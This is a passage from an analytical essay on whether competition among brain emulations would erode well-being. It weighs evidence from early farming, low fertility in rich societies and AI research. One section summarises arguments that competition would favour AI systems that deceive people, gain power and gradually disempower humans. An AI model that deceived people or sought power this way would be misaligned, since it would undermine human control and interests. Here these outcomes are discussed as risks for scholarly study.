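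Some philosophers disagree, because they think people should favour theories on which more observers exist. On that view, her existence does support the higher figure. But even if they are right, her existence would show only that life often gets as far as producing observers, not what happens when observers can copy and edit themselves.

Bostrom thinks a close study of evolutionary history might get around the selection effect. For example, eyes evolved many times in separate lineages, so they probably did not require extraordinary luck. A step that happened only once is harder to interpret, because it may have been easy or extremely improbable.

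People can only observe a history that produced observers, but that history need not have been a happy one. They could easily have found that every major advance in technology had made their lives worse. How well people have lived throughout human history is therefore better evidence about competition than the fact that they exist, and that record is mixed.

### Farming and health

Assadi uses the spread of farming as an example of a change that competition forced on people. Farming produced more food per unit of land than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move, die or take up farming. If a valley could feed either 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers could be in much worse health and still win. Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen this outcome, but nobody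 in the Stone Age could coordinate the whole world to prevent it.

The evidence that farming harmed health comes largely from skeletons. Hunger or illness in childhood can leave grooves in the teeth and stunt growth. Assadi cites Larsen (1995) and Lambert (2009) for the claim that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than people who lived before farming. When the researchers also allowed for differences in ancestry, the gap fell to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant.

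Damaged bones can also be misleading. Wood, Milner and colleagues (1992), in *The Osteological Paradox*, point out that diseases take time to mark a skeleton. Someone who dies quickly of an infection may leave healthy-looking bones, while someone who survives for years leaves scarred ones. More scars among farmers could therefore mean that more of them survived their illnesses. This problem affects height less, since short adults have already survived childhood, but height measures only one aspect of health.

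The role of competition is also uncertain. Assadi calls his account only a plausible interpretation of the evidence. Some foragers may have copied their neighbours because they wanted stored grain or a settled home. Each group would then have chosen to farm without anyone choosing a world of farmers, much as the woman in the earlier example chose each small trade without choosing to lose herself.

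If the usual account is right, farming is good evidence that competition can make life worse for thousands of years while population grows. This counts against any claim that selection reliably favours well-being, but it is much weaker evidence that everything of value could disappear. Early farmers were still conscious, and they still had families, jokes and music. They also had human brains, which their rivals could not edit, so farming is better evidence of how competition affects living conditions than of how it might affect minds.

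### Small families in rich societies

Modern fertility seems to be evidence against the idea that selection always gives reproduction priority over everything else. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Some policies also persist even though they put countries at a disadvantage. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make those countries more competitive.

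Bostrom considers low fertility a temporary disequilibrium, another case of mismatch between human desires and modern conditions. If technology and society stayed as they are now, he expects selection would eventually remove this mismatch. People might come to want descendants for their own sake or develop an instinctive dislike of birth control. Cultural change could raise fertility faster than genetic change if a movement that favoured large families came to dominate.

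The Hutterite average of nine children shows how fast that could happen. If every child survived, stayed in the community and had as many children, the group would grow four and a half times in each generation. Starting at one person in 100,000, it would outnumber a stable population in eight generations, or about 200 years. But Bostrom's figure comes from a study published in 1953, and the calculation fails if later generations leave or have smaller families, which researchers can check. If groups like the Hutterites keep their children and their birth rates for several more generations, that would support Bostrom's account. If fertility falls in each group as it becomes richer, culture may resist selection for much longer than he expects.

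Assadi gives two reasons why the present freedom from competition might not last. First, income per person cannot grow forever on limited resources, and a growing population could eventually push it back to subsistence. Second, rapid technological change now keeps altering which customs are advantageous, so selection has little time to spread any of them. If technological progress slowed, the most competitive customs would have time to take over.

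Even a long period of low human fertility would offer limited reassurance about emulations, because an emulation that wanted many copies of itself could make them almost instantly.

### AI systems as a partial analogue

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, later systems retain features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that replace people, deceive others and gain power. Emulations would meet the same conditions and face similar pressures. But they would begin with human motives, so a bad outcome among AI systems would not show that emulations must have a bad outcome too.

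*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and people could lose influence without a sudden seizure of power. Biological humans in an emulation economy would face the same problem. This bears on Hanson's argument about shared law because it suggests that courts might keep working while the people who own property lose their power to shape the law.

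Researchers can test predictions of both arguments before emulations exist. They could let many AI agents compete for computing time, copy those that earn the most, and see whether traits that bring no income disappear. They could also track whether governments become less responsive to citizens as taxes on human work provide less of their revenue. If citizens keep their influence after their work stops mattering economically, that would be an encouraging sign for biological humans living among emulations.

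### Tests of the remaining premises

The claim that poor emulations would have lives worth living needs evidence about how productive people feel. Researchers could contact high performers in demanding jobs at random moments and ask about their mood, rather than asking them to judge their lives overall. They could also ask which of them would agree to live as copies on subsistence pay. Hanson's case would be stronger if those who agreed were mostly cheerful than if many agreed mainly because they feared death or couldn't stop working.

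The table sets out what would count for and against the main premises.

| Premise | Supporting observation | Opposing observation | Available before human emulations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan captures an individual's values | A copy of a trained animal has that animal's learned preferences | The copy behaves normally for its species but lacks them | Yes, in animals |
| Emulations would be conscious | Consciousness in human brains follows organisation alone | It follows a physical property that computers lack | Partly; behaviour cannot settle it |
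| Poor emulations would have good lives | Productive people who would accept copying usually feel well | They are driven mainly by fear or compulsion | Partly, from human workers |
| Human faculties work only as a package | Swapping one faculty between mouse models damages many others | The swapped part works after little retraining | Partly, once whole mouse maps exist |
| Copies would keep their goals | Animal emulations change no more than the originals do | They learn lessons that the originals would not | Partly, in animals |
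| Preferences can resist selection | Fertility falls even in groups that favour large families | Such groups keep growing and retain their children | Yes, but over generations |
| Shared law would protect unproductive owners | Powerful groups respect such owners even when the law could exclude them | States rob one group while protecting everyone else | Yes, from history |
| Cosmic expansion limits the race for resources | Dark energy's ratio of pressure to density stays near −1 | The ratio proves to be −1/3 or higher | Yes, from astronomy |
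| Emulations would arrive before cheap AGI | Researchers emulate a mouse while AI still cannot do most jobs | AI does most jobs before anyone emulates a mouse | Yes |
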